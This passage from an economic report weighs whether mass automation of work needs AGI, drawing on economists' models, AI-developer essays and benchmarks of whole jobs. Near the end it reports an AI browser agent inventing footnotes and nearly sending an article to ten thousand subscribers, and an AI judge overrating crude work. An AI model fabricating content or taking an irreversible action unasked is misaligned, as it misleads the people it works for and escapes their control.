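Mechanize is one of the firms that build practice environments and sell them to AI laboratories. It began with software engineering and says it eventually wants to enable the automation of all valuable work. Its founders launched it in April 2025 with *Announcing Mechanize Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), which put the potential market at the total pay of the world's workers, around $60 trillion a year, including about $18 trillion in the United States. The company's investors include both Douglas and Patel, who took opposite sides in the argument about white-collar work.

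A month later, the founders set out their method in more detail in *How to fully automate software engineering* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025). They expect the automation of a valuable occupation to begin with training on data from professionals doing the job, followed by reinforcement learning in environments built to capture more of what the job involves. In the crude environments of the time, a model might have no internet access, no way to search the office messaging system and no more than one or two colleagues to work with. It is also hard to automatically grade things like whether code will be easy to maintain, or whether an engineer has understood a customer who can't say exactly what she wants.

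So far this resembles the plan that Bricken and Douglas described, but the founders don't think a collection of narrow skills would be enough. They say reinforcement learning produces models that are very good at the tasks they practised but poor at unfamiliar ones, and they blame a lack of varied practice. They expect models trained in richer environments to develop more general abilities and eventually to learn from success and failure at work, as people do. They think replacing software engineers completely will take an AI remote worker that can substitute for a person in any task at a computer. That replacement might come only after AI has taken over a large share of other white-collar jobs.

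Mechanize's founders propose to build environments job by job, but as a route to a general learner, so their plan only partly supports the specialised-systems position. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) think that models will need practice that would take a person something like 10,000 years, spread over thousands of environments, before they can adapt quickly to new tasks. For comparison, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person roughly six years of continuous effort at five minutes each. They suggest that much of the practice could come from asking models to reproduce existing software, since a program can check whether the copy behaves like the original. But they doubt that this kind of training would automate all labour, because a model that can copy complex software may still be poor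 at management and open-ended planning.

They sell environments, so they have a commercial interest in saying that AI needs many more of them. That interest doesn't obviously give them a reason to predict that AGI is far off, yet two of the founders, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, argued in another interview with Patel that it was about three decades away. This makes their doubts about narrow training somewhat more credible.

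### Physical work

Bricken and Douglas discussed office work and thought that robots would lag behind. Bricken described a grim possibility in which AI does all the thinking and people wearing earphones and glasses do the physical work for it. RethinkX's *Myth* (2026) disputes the idea that physical work has to wait. RethinkX is a research group that forecasts rapid technological disruption, and the page, published in June 2026, also promotes its other work on humanoid robots. *Myth* argues that a robot needs to be good at folding laundry, stocking shelves, welding seams or picking fruit, and that a set of narrow systems with a body can do this without general intelligence. Its main example of a narrow system is AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that only predicts the shapes of proteins and earned its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

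AlphaFold is good evidence that a system can far exceed people at one valuable task without being general, but poor evidence about whole jobs. Biologists had spent decades determining protein structures by experiment, which gave AlphaFold a large set of examples with known answers, all in one standard form. Fruit picking has no comparable set of examples, and the trees differ from one orchard to the next. Welding the same seam on a production line resembles AlphaFold's task much more than folding clothes in a stranger's house does.

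To get the missing data, RethinkX proposes that people operate robots remotely where the software isn't good enough, so that the software can learn from what they do. The person supplies the intelligence and the robot does the physical work, the reverse of Bricken's picture. This would put robots into real workplaces early, but it doesn't automate much by itself, since a robot with a full-time operator still needs one worker, though perhaps one in a country with lower wages. It begins to save labour when each robot needs help only occasionally, so that one operator can look after several.

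The page also makes its case too easy by describing AGI as fully sapient and treating the opposing view as a confusion between capability and consciousness. Patel's argument is about learning on the job, not consciousness, and pointing to superhuman chess programs doesn't rebut it.

### What one more task costs

Whether specialised systems can cover most work depends heavily on the price of adding a task. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an occupation employs 100,000 people at $80,000 a year, for a total of $8 billion. Suppose also that the job consists of 500 tasks that are much the same at every employer, and that training a system to do each one costs $2 million. All the training would then cost $1 billion, or about six and a half weeks of the occupation's pay. Even at ten times that price, it would pay for itself in fifteen months, leaving aside the cost of running the systems.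 On these figures, Bricken and Douglas would be right that the expense hardly matters.

If a task exists at only one firm and uses $20,000 of somebody's time a year, a system that costs $2 million to train would take a hundred years to pay for itself. To recover the money within three years, the developer would need 34 firms with the same task.

The real price is uncertain. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) estimated the cost of a single training exercise. An exercise is much smaller than a task in the sense used here. They assumed that a model would attempt each exercise 64 times, producing half a million tokens per attempt at $15 per million, for a total of $480. Using the exercise in five training runs would bring the computing cost to $2,400, and they predicted that laboratories would soon pay a few thousand dollars more to have someone create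 it. If each exercise costs $5,000 altogether, $2 million buys 400. That might be plenty to train a model to reconcile invoices if it can already interpret them, but far too few to teach it a new skill.

Practice of this kind is expensive partly because each attempt teaches the model so little. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, explains that a model trained to predict text learns from every token, while a model practising a checkable task may have to produce thousands or even millions of tokens before it gets feedback on whether it succeeded.

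Drexler would answer that AI will take over the creation of new services, so the price will fall. That had not happened on any scale in 2025. Mechanize described a process in which one engineer thinks of each exercise, works out how to grade it and checks its quality, though it expected to automate more of this over time. Mercor (2025), which supplies human experts to AI laboratories and so has an interest in their staying useful, asked 100 people to set problems that a model would fail, and reported that only 20 could still do so after six months. All 100 could contribute again once Mercor gave the model more tools and asked for problems that would take a person over ten hours. People were still needed for the training, but they had to keep moving to harder work.

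If the cost of adding a task fell from $2 million to $20,000, automating the task at the single firm would pay for itself in a year. The distinction between shared and local work would then matter much less.

Until then, how much labour specialised systems can save depends on how workers' hours divide between shared and local tasks. Suppose everyone in the invented occupation spends 70 percent of their time on shared tasks and 30 percent on local ones. No worker's job is fully automatable, as Patel would expect. Yet machines could do $5.6 billion of the $8 billion of work, and the rest would fill only 30,000 full-time jobs. A large firm could combine the leftover tasks of ten employees into three jobs. A firm with a single bookkeeper would have to cut her hours or give her other work. If the proportions were reversed, specialised systems would save only 30 percent of the labour, and the general-learner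 position would be right about this occupation.

Patel's hundred small tasks a day imply that a large share of work is local. Bricken and Douglas must think that the share is small, or that data on local tasks is cheap too. Neither side offered a measurement. Firms can also reduce that share by changing their work to suit the machine. Many small businesses gave up their own ways of doing payroll when they bought standard software, because the saving was worth more to them than keeping the old method. They would have a much stronger reason to make similar changes if doing so saved most of a salary. A hospital or a law firm whose clients pay for individual attention would find such changes harder.

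### Is a complete set of services already AGI?

Drexler says that a collection of specialised systems can count as general intelligence. He takes general intelligence to require an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and a collection that can create any service on request has that ability, even if no single system in it does. He said in his talk that the C in CAIS (comprehensive AI services) "does the work of the G in AGI". He avoided the term AGI because people who used it usually had in mind a single agent with goals.

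If Drexler is right, part of the dispute about whether mass automation needs AGI is about what "AGI" means. Someone who says it does, meaning that machines must together be able to learn any job, doesn't disagree with him. His complete collection of specialised systems could also meet the definitions of AGI in OpenAI's charter and Patel's. RethinkX expects machines without general intelligence to do virtually everything better and more cheaply than people by the 2040s, but those machines would count as AGI under either definition.

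Bricken and Douglas's claim about a stall is different, because the models they describe can't create new services for themselves. People would choose the tasks, collect the data and train the models. The result wouldn't be AGI under any reasonable definition based on cognitive ability, so if it did most white-collar work, mass automation would have come before AGI. Changing the definitions won't settle the disagreement over whether that can happen.

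The disagreement is much more about cost than speed. Suppose that each year new kinds of task make up 10 percent of the hours worked in an occupation, and that training a system for each takes six months. People would be doing about 5 percent of the work at any moment. With a two-year delay, they would be doing 20 percent, so machines could still do most of the labour even if they took far longer than a person to start on a new task. But this assumes that somebody eventually pays to train a system for every new task. Tasks too small or too local to justify the price would stay with people indefinitely, and they would accumulate. The labour ministry would therefore do well to track the cost of automating one more task at an ordinary firm.

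## The case that even general AI would leave much work to people

If one system could learn and do any job, the cost of adding a task would no longer matter, but some people think humans would still do much of the work. Some of them expect delays in automation that would end after a few decades. Others describe work that might stay with humans indefinitely, though not necessarily at a good wage.

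### Work that isn't worth the computing power

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, treats AGI as the knowledge of how to turn computing power into any kind of useful work, including physical work. He separates this knowledge from the computing power itself, which is limited at any moment even if it keeps growing. AGI makes it possible for machines to do every task, but some tasks may not be the best use of the available computing power.

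Restrepo's main distinction is between two kinds of work. Work is a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing unless the amount of that work grows too, or its price rises without limit. Likely examples are producing energy, feeding people and maintaining infrastructure. Work is supplementary if its quantity can stay fixed while everything else grows, without its price rising very far. Restrepo suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics. (In Restrepo's July 2025 draft the term was "accessory" work.)

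In the model, machines eventually do some of every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose AI produced all the energy and people made all the deliveries. As computing power grew, energy output would keep rising, but the number of workers would still limit deliveries. At some point, additional computing power would be more useful for deliveries than for energy. People could keep making deliveries alongside the machines, or move to supplementary work that nobody had found worth automating.

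The cost of computing limits wages. If a machine can make a delivery with $5 of computing, nobody will pay a person more than $5 to make it. The wage doesn't fall to zero, because hiring the person frees $5 of computing for something else. Supplementary work that is left entirely to people pays less than the cost of the computing needed to replace them, since otherwise somebody would automate it.

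People can keep working while labour's share of income falls close to zero. Suppose all workers together produce 100 units of output and computers produce another 100, so labour earns half of all income. If computing power then doubles ten times, computers produce 102,400 units. The workers still have jobs and earn 100, but their share of income is now about 0.1 percent. Restrepo puts a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second, so eight billion brains perform at most about 10²⁸. He cites an estimate that the world's computers could eventually reach 10⁵⁴.

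Restrepo also argues that total wages would be no lower than before AGI. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before, so in a competitive economy they must earn at least that much outside it. This applies to workers as a group, but some individuals could lose heavily. If computing power is the constraint, tasks pass to machines gradually and total wages rise along the way. If computing is plentiful and the constraint is knowing how to automate each task, pay can drop suddenly, because workers whose last unautomated task goes to machines lose the premium they earned for being the only ones who could do it.

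The argument also assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If land or energy is scarce too, people in a zone without AI would have to compete with data centres for it. Restrepo expects AI to help expand the supply of both. He also notes that people own the land as well as their labour, though higher rents would not help workers who own no land.

Lichtenberg's *Fortune* article, *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (2026), presented Restrepo's argument as a prediction about most jobs. Restrepo only calls it an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work may never be automated. The model doesn't estimate how much work is supplementary, and if none is, machines end up doing some of every kind of work.

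A more familiar argument for human work relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can either solve 100 research problems or tend 10 gardens, while a person can solve 1 problem or tend 5 gardens. Each garden the AI tends leaves 10 research problems unsolved, so it makes sense to leave the gardens to the person. In *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, Tabarrok (2025) also argues from history that the incomes of low-skilled workers rose over three centuries, even though population growth, transport and communications brought tens or hundreds of millions of additional people, many of them more able, into each worker's labour market.

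Those competitors were people, who take decades to raise and need wages to live on. If someone can supply another hour of AI gardening for $2, a gardener who works at half the AI's speed can't charge more than $1 an hour, however valuable research is. Commenters on Tabarrok's essay made a similar objection, that comparative advantage may guarantee a person work but not a wage that buys enough food.

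### Weak links

Other economists expect people to remain important because some tasks will hold back the rest. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that computers can invert matrices, a routine calculation, very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. A task like this is a weak link if doing more of the other tasks can't easily make up for doing too little of it.

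Economists measure how easily this can happen by the elasticity of substitution. At zero, the scarcest task alone determines output, as when a car needs four wheels and extra engines don't help. At one or above, enough of one task can make up for a shortage of another. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, both at Stanford, use 0.5 as their main value. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, combine tasks with a standard formula which, at 0.5 and with *n* equally important tasks, reduces to the harmonic mean:

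Y = n / (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + … + 1/Yₙ)

Here Y is total output and Y₁ to Yₙ are the amounts of each task done. If people do one unit of each of ten tasks, output is 10 divided by 10, or 1. If machines then do nine of the tasks without limit, nine of the fractions shrink to zero and the last is still 1, so output rises to 10. If the workers from those nine tasks all move to the tenth and do it equally well, ten units of it get done, so the last fraction falls to 1/10 and output rises to 100.

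Unlimited automation of 90 percent of tasks therefore raises output at most tenfold if the labour on each remaining task stays fixed, and at most a hundredfold if all the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. These gains are enormous by ordinary standards, but finite. In the second case everyone still has work, even though machines do 90 percent of the tasks. Labour would also receive all the income, because the machines' contribution would be so plentiful that its price would fall to zero.

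This is the opposite of Restrepo's result, and the difference comes from the last tenth of tasks. Labour's share of income rises towards 100 percent if machines can never do them, but falls towards zero if machines can do them too and keep multiplying.

The gains depend heavily on the elasticity. At 0.75, the tenfold gain becomes a thousandfold and the hundredfold gain ten-thousandfold. At 0.25, they shrink to about twofold and 22-fold. To defend their choice of 0.5, Jones and Tonetti cite studies of how easily firms substitute machines for workers, which typically find values near 0.5. They also note that computers' share of business income has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent even though computing power has grown enormously, as one would expect if tasks were poor substitutes.

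They apply the same reasoning to AI that does all cognitive work without limit. If that work accounts for a third of GDP, output rises by only 50 percent. But this calculation holds the rest of the economy fixed, so it leaves the displaced office workers idle. If those workers instead joined the people doing the other half of the economy's labour, and were equally good at it, output would double. An AI that was general only in its cognitive abilities could therefore leave a great deal of physical work for people and make that work more valuable.

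To estimate how fast this would happen, Jones and Tonetti fitted a larger model, in which automation also speeds up research, to American data since 1950. In the March 2026 version, if AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth rises to only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth accelerates until income becomes infinite around 2060. Nobody expects infinite income, but in the model this happens when the last weak links disappear.

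The large difference between those two results is a good reason not to rely on either. The data on past automation are also weak. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge when machines had taken them over. In January they calculated that, without any new automation after 1950, American business would have lost at least 134 percent of its subsequent productivity growth. By March they had revised the figure to 87 percent. They describe both versions as preliminary.

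The January version gave output only 4 percent above its previous trend by 2040 and 19 percent above it by 2060. Adding a single 25 percent increase in research productivity raised the gain after twenty years from 4 percent to 22 percent. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces much of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously they take weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) objects that automation arrives too late even in the fastest scenario, which has 13 percent growth by 2040, and expects growth of at least 30 percent by then.

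That objection is especially relevant to AGI. Although a model fitted to seventy years of gradual automation can explain why partial automation brings disappointing gains, it can't show that people would keep doing the remaining tasks for decades after someone built a machine that could do them.

### Whether human tasks run out

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh consider whether some tasks must always be left for people. They break work into very small tasks, such as recognising the expression on a student's face, and rank them by how much computing a machine needs for each. As computing improves, machines can do more complex tasks. If there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be, machines can eventually do them all, but otherwise some will always remain.

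The brain's computing capacity is finite, which is a good reason to expect a limit on how complex the tasks people do can be. But Korinek and Suh note that a task can also count as too complex to automate if machines could do it and society chooses not to let them. Law or custom could therefore keep some work human even if the brain's capacity is finite.

Wages can collapse before machines can do everything. As machines take over tasks, displaced workers have to share the ones that remain. Wages rise at first because the economy becomes more productive, but eventually the crowding pushes them down. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, capital is ten times as plentiful as labour and tasks are very poor substitutes for one another. Wages begin to drop when machines can do about 83 percent of tasks, and have fallen by about 85 percent by the time machines can do 91 percent. A labour ministry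 that watched only wages might see them grow strongly until shortly before the collapse.

Building more machines helps workers in this model, because the remaining human tasks become more valuable when there is more capital to go with them. Wages therefore depend on how fast investment grows relative to automation. With the values used in Korinek and Suh's simulations, and no limit on how complex tasks can be, wages grow in the long run unless machines take over more than 18 percent of the remaining tasks each year.

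Their simulations of four possible futures show how much the assumptions matter:

| Scenario | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 percent of remaining tasks automated each year, with no limit on complexity | Grows about 2 percent a year | Rise indefinitely |
| All tasks automated within 20 years | Growth eventually reaches 18 percent a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
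| All tasks automated within 5 years | The same growth, reached sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Rapid automation of many tasks, with a long tail of harder ones | Surges, then grows more slowly | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

Even in the optimistic case, wages can stop rising if a natural resource is scarce. When Korinek and Suh add a scarce resource that earns a tenth of all income, wages in the first scenario peak after about ten years, even though there are always tasks that only people can do. The scarcity holds back investment, so automation eventually outpaces it.

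In these models, and in Restrepo's, everyone works at whatever wage the market sets, including in jobs that machines could do, so a wage collapse doesn't cause unemployment. Real people may refuse a very low wage or be unable to live on it, and a minimum-wage law may forbid employers to offer it. The models are therefore better evidence about what human work would be worth than about how many people would still have jobs.

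### Work that people want a person to do

People might keep doing some work because customers or citizens want a person to do it. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. They find that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even after machines can do everything.

People may want a human to do a job because they prefer it or because they believe a human ought to do it. Someone may enjoy a concert more when people are playing, though this taste could weaken as the alternatives improve. Others believe that a person ought to decide whether a defendant goes to prison. A sufficiently good machine could change their minds if they believe this because people make better decisions, but its better judgement would be irrelevant if they believe that only a person has the standing to punish another.

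Even a mild preference for human work could in principle sustain a lot of it. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) gives an example in which machine-made goods can add up to 10 points to a person's satisfaction and human-made goods at most 1. A poor person buys only machine-made goods. But once people are rich enough to have almost all of the 10 points, doubling their appliances and clothes adds almost nothing, while a concert still adds something. They then spend nearly all their income on human work, although it provides only a small part of their satisfaction.

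Forethought nevertheless concludes that labour's share of income will probably fall towards zero. Human work would compete for spending with other things that stay scarce, such as natural beaches and historical artefacts, and with things whose value depends on having more than a rival, such as weapons and perhaps lawyers in a dispute. Human services also take up the customer's time. A person who prefers a driverless taxi won't take one with a driver even if the ride is free, and an evening at an ordinary concert means missing any better entertainment that machines can offer.

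Little in today's economy suggests that such work could grow to make up most of it. Arts, entertainment and recreation account for 1.1 percent of American GDP, and wages in the sector for less than 0.6 percent. Care, teaching and religious work would add to this, but people value much of that work for its results as well as for the person who does it. If a machine taught children far better, many parents would probably accept it. Forethought doesn't claim that wages must fall, since people could earn more than they do now and still receive a tiny share of a much larger economy.

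### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor, who object to defining AGI by its economic effects, think employers will take decades to make full use of AI. Narayanan presented a current version of their argument at a machine-learning conference in July 2026. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he distinguishes between better models, the products built on them, early use of those products, and the reorganisation of work around them. He expects the reorganisation to take decades and thinks it has barely started, even in software.

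His main precedent is electricity. Factory owners first replaced the steam engine with electric power but kept the old arrangement of belts and gears, and they gained little. The large gains came about forty years later, when owners rearranged whole factories to take advantage of being able to deliver power wherever a machine needed it. This also required new ways of training and hiring workers.

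Narayanan adds that AI is less ready for independent work than its test scores suggest. A system with 70 percent accuracy might always succeed at the same 70 percent of tasks, and an employer could safely give it those. Or it might fail unpredictably 30 percent of the time on any task, and somebody would have to check everything. Ordinary tests give both systems the same score. His team therefore measured reliability by testing whether models were consistent, coped with small changes, detected their own failures and avoided irreversible damage. Over roughly two years, reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points, while accuracy rose sharply.

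Software engineering also has weak links. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was about a third of the work. The rest was deciding what to build, then testing it, integrating it and taking responsibility for it. If AI cut the coding time to zero and the rest took as long as before, an engineer could produce only 50 percent more software. He thinks the rest of the work is growing, because there is more code to specify and check.

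Other obstacles lie outside the models. Companies have to connect AI to their existing systems and give it knowledge that professionals have never written down. Regulation often forbids uses of AI that would otherwise be productive, sometimes for good reasons. Narayanan thinks that if people dealt with these obstacles, today's models could transform the economy over a couple of decades without any further improvement. But he denies that any achievement in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

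Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, expects much less in the near term. In 2024 he estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, according to Jones and Tonetti. Productivity would then be less than about 1 percent higher after ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's data choices and estimated 0.7 points a year, or about 7 percent over the decade. Both estimates date from before coding agents worked well, and neither describes an economy with AGI, where a machine could do any job, so they are mainly evidence for a slow start.

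### The reply: hiring an AI

The main reply to the adoption argument is that firms could adopt a sufficiently general AI as easily as they hire a skilled newcomer. Patel argues that firms hire people all the time without reorganising. Factories had to adapt to electric motors, but a new employee adapts to the firm by learning its software, reading its documents and asking colleagues about whatever nobody wrote down. If an AI could do the same, it would do most of the adapting itself.

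Such an AI could spread much faster than electricity, which took forty years, even if employers never dismissed anyone. Suppose a fifth of a firm's human staff leave each year and the firm fills their jobs with AI. People would hold about half of the jobs after three years and about a third after five. New firms could start with almost no human staff.

AI as Normal Technology rejects the idea of a "drop-in replacement" for workers because electricity wasn't one. But that shows only that electricity lacked the abilities that make a new worker easy to employ. Narayanan's evidence on reliability is stronger because it concerns AI itself. An assistant that fails unpredictably isn't equivalent to a skilled new worker, even if it scores well on tests.

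The two sides are therefore partly talking about different systems. Narayanan describes systems that are widely capable but unreliable and short of local knowledge, which could count as AGI under some cognitive definitions. The reply assumes a system that has overcome those weaknesses. If AGI means the kind of system Narayanan describes, slow adoption could leave people with most of their work for decades. If it means a system without those weaknesses, the case for a delay rests on other obstacles.

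However good an AI surgeon is, a hospital can't use it unless the law allows it to operate. Insurers and courts would also need to settle who pays for its mistakes, and some patients would insist on a human surgeon. Licensing rules could protect particular occupations for a long time, but a general AI could still take over a lot of office work that requires no licence.

There might also be too little computing power to run enough AI workers. Restrepo cites a 2023 estimate that all the world's computers could perform about 10²¹ operations per second. If an AI worker needed as much computing as a human brain, that would have been enough for only 1,000 to 100,000 AI workers. Computing capacity has grown since then, and an AI may need far less than a brain for most jobs. But if it did need as much as a brain, firms would at first use general AI where it was worth most and keep hiring people for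 everything else. How long that lasted would depend on how quickly companies could build data centres and reduce the computing each job required.

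## What AI can do of whole jobs, and what has happened to employment

The three positions imply different things about the present. If most jobs need a general learner, AI should do well on tasks that come with all the necessary information and much worse on work that depends on knowing a particular employer. People with years of such knowledge should also be safer than beginners. If specialised systems are enough, whole occupations should begin to shrink wherever developers have trained AI for most of the tasks, even though models still can't learn on the job. The remaining-work position is mainly about what happens once general AI exists, so current evidence can test only its claim about slow adoption. If that claim is right, employers should be using AI for much less than it can do.

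All three are compatible with little change in total employment so far. Looking at which work AI fails at and which workers lose out first is more informative.

### Single tasks and complete projects

GDPval, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, covers 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on a computer. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks, which take a person about seven hours on average. In one, an account manager prepares a price quote for a customer buying medical equipment. Other professionals in the same field compare the AI's work with a person's, without knowing which is which. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, equalled or beat the professional in 47.6 percent of comparisons, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can Already Do Some Work Tasks*. By April 2026, GPT‑5.5 did so in 84.9 percent, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5*.

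For OpenAI's next models, *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives results on a GDPval variant called GDPval-AA, which ranks models against one another with Elo ratings, as in chess. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 1,748 and GPT-5.5 about 1,494. By the usual chess formula, that gap means a judge would prefer the newer model's work roughly four times in five. Models evidently kept improving, but these ratings don't measure how often they match a professional.

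GDPval's tasks are tidier than most office work. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that the AI receives everything it needs in a single request and never has to ask a question or search through a company's files. They compare GDPval with APEX-Agents, a test of investment banking, consulting and corporate law tasks in which the relevant documents are mixed with unrelated ones. Those tasks take experts only about two hours, yet the best score in February 2026 was 30 percent, compared with 74 percent on GDPval at the time. The untidy files may explain part of the difference, but APEX-Agents' developers also revised its tasks to make them harder for models.

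Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests AI on 240 complete projects that clients had already paid freelancers to do. On average, the projects took people 29 hours and cost about $630, though half cost $200 or less. One project is a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five short animations of its features. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The test leaves out physical work and anything that requires talking to the client, such as tutoring.

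When the index appeared in October 2025, the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reports 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5. Import AI (2026) dates this update to July and reports 16.1 percent for Fable 5, a score the developers have since lowered. Better models account for only part of the increase. At launch, agents could spend at most $30 on each project, whereas Fable 5 could spend $150, work for up to 24 hours on a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and revise its work after criticism from a second agent.

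At a success rate of 15.8 percent, AI would not be cheaper than freelancers if clients used it for every project. If every attempt cost the full $150, each acceptable project would cost about $950. Many attempts probably cost less, and a client who could tell in advance which projects suited AI would avoid most of the failures, but somebody would still have to check the results.

### Why the scores are so far apart

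GPT-5.5 matched professionals on 85 percent of GDPval's tasks but completed only 6 percent of the freelance projects. One possible reason is that mistakes accumulate. Suppose a project has 17 parts, a model does each part acceptably 85 percent of the time, and one bad part ruins the project. If the failures are independent, the model will complete about 6 percent of projects. With a 95 percent success rate on each part, it would complete about 42 percent, so scores on whole projects can stay low for a long time and then climb quickly.

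The Center for AI Safety found, however, that models succeeded about as often on long projects as on short ones, or slightly more often. They couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but they took minutes to finish some digital art and programming that would have taken a person hours. A project therefore seems more likely to fail because it needs a skill the model lacks than because it is long. The two tests also cover different skills, since GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, while the freelance projects mostly involve images, sound, video or 3D design.

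AI is also poor at noticing these failures. One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude. The test's developers tried replacing human evaluators with an AI judge. They adjusted it to agree with people's overall verdict on older AI models, but it then passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as people did. To catch the fake bathroom picture, a judge has to open the design software and inspect the 3D model. AI still does that kind of computer use badly, so for now employers have to pay a person to find the projects they can use.

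The missing skills mostly don't seem to be ones that agents would gain from experience with a particular client. A freelancer often starts a project knowing nothing about the client beyond the brief, so AI is at less of a disadvantage on the index than it would be in ordinary employment. Agents have improved rapidly on the index without continual learning, which supports Greenblatt's view that other weaknesses were holding them back. But because freelance projects often require so little knowledge of the client, a high score would not show that an AI could replace an employee of six years.

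### Longer tasks and judgement

In programming, longer tasks tend to be harder for AI, and METR's time horizon relies on this pattern. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's researchers first estimate how long each task takes a human expert. They then fit a curve to each model's results, showing how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the model's predicted chance of success is 50 percent.

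*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. From 2019 to early 2025, it doubled about every seven months.

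The trend is more reliable than the exact number of hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler varied the assumptions about human working times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. But people's speeds vary widely, and a consistent error as large as that variation would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. A horizon of 40 hours could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. Human times for the longest tasks are especially uncertain. In an earlier version of the test, described in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), researchers timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the times for the rest.

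Equal proportional increases in time horizon also don't represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 models and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

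METR's update also included tasks that can't be checked automatically, and AI did worse on them. Researchers asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. These results fit Douglas's view that AI learns best where feedback is good. They are a problem for the claim that existing methods are enough for white-collar work, unless companies can also find good feedback for judgement.

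A week-long time horizon on software tasks doesn't establish whether AI will be able to do a small business's taxes, which Patel considers an even bet, because that job also involves chasing people for receipts.

### Handing over real work

Ordinary workers can test AI on their own jobs without the expense of building a benchmark. In early 2026, a researcher at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, spent 30 to 60 minutes per task trying to hand three tasks over to AI (*How close is AI to taking my job?*, 2026).

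The most technical task was to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than forty adjustable settings. Claude Code had the published paper and the original site to work from. It quickly produced a working page, but many of the page's predictions differed greatly from the real model's, and a feature for comparing scenarios was missing. The researcher guessed that the task would take a person several days.

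For the second task, Claude Opus 4.5 had to write a newsletter article from data that the researcher supplied. The first draft had no graphs, omitted some of the survey questions it was supposed to discuss, and offered explanations without evidence. The researcher gave about forty comments over two rounds. Claude fixed some problems but introduced others, and the researcher eventually preferred to start from scratch. This resembles Patel's experience with his podcast. But the researcher thought that Claude's weaknesses in data analysis and graphing were often a bigger problem than its prose, and that it also lacked information about the researcher's preferences. Only that missing information is clearly a matter of local knowledge.

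AI did worst at the task that was easiest for a person, which was copying a finished article from Google Docs to two websites. The job is tedious and takes about two hours. Claude's browser extension had trouble selecting the text and resorted to reading the document one screenshot at a time. ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text to one of the sites but invented the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

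The trial depended on one person's standards, and the researcher deliberately chose tasks that would be hard for AI. Several generations of models have appeared since, so someone repeating it now might get much better results. It still helps show why completing the three tasks wouldn't complete the job. If AI could write all the questions for Epoch's podcast, the researchers would put more effort into following up the guest's answers. They might not notice how much that skill mattered until AI was doing the easier part of the work.

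Anthropic has made a much larger claim about its own work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, and people supervised the work that Claude led. Claude's share of the company's code contributions was over 90 percent in September. The difference shows that AI can do most of one task while people still direct most of the job.

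AI judges can rate work too highly, as they did with the freelance projects, where the error was larger for newer models. If the ratings for August were three times too high and those for February were accurate, Claude's share would still have risen from under 1 percent to about 9 percent. So the increase is probably real, but the 26 percent figure is less certain. That figure would be easier to judge if outside researchers had rated a sample of the same work.

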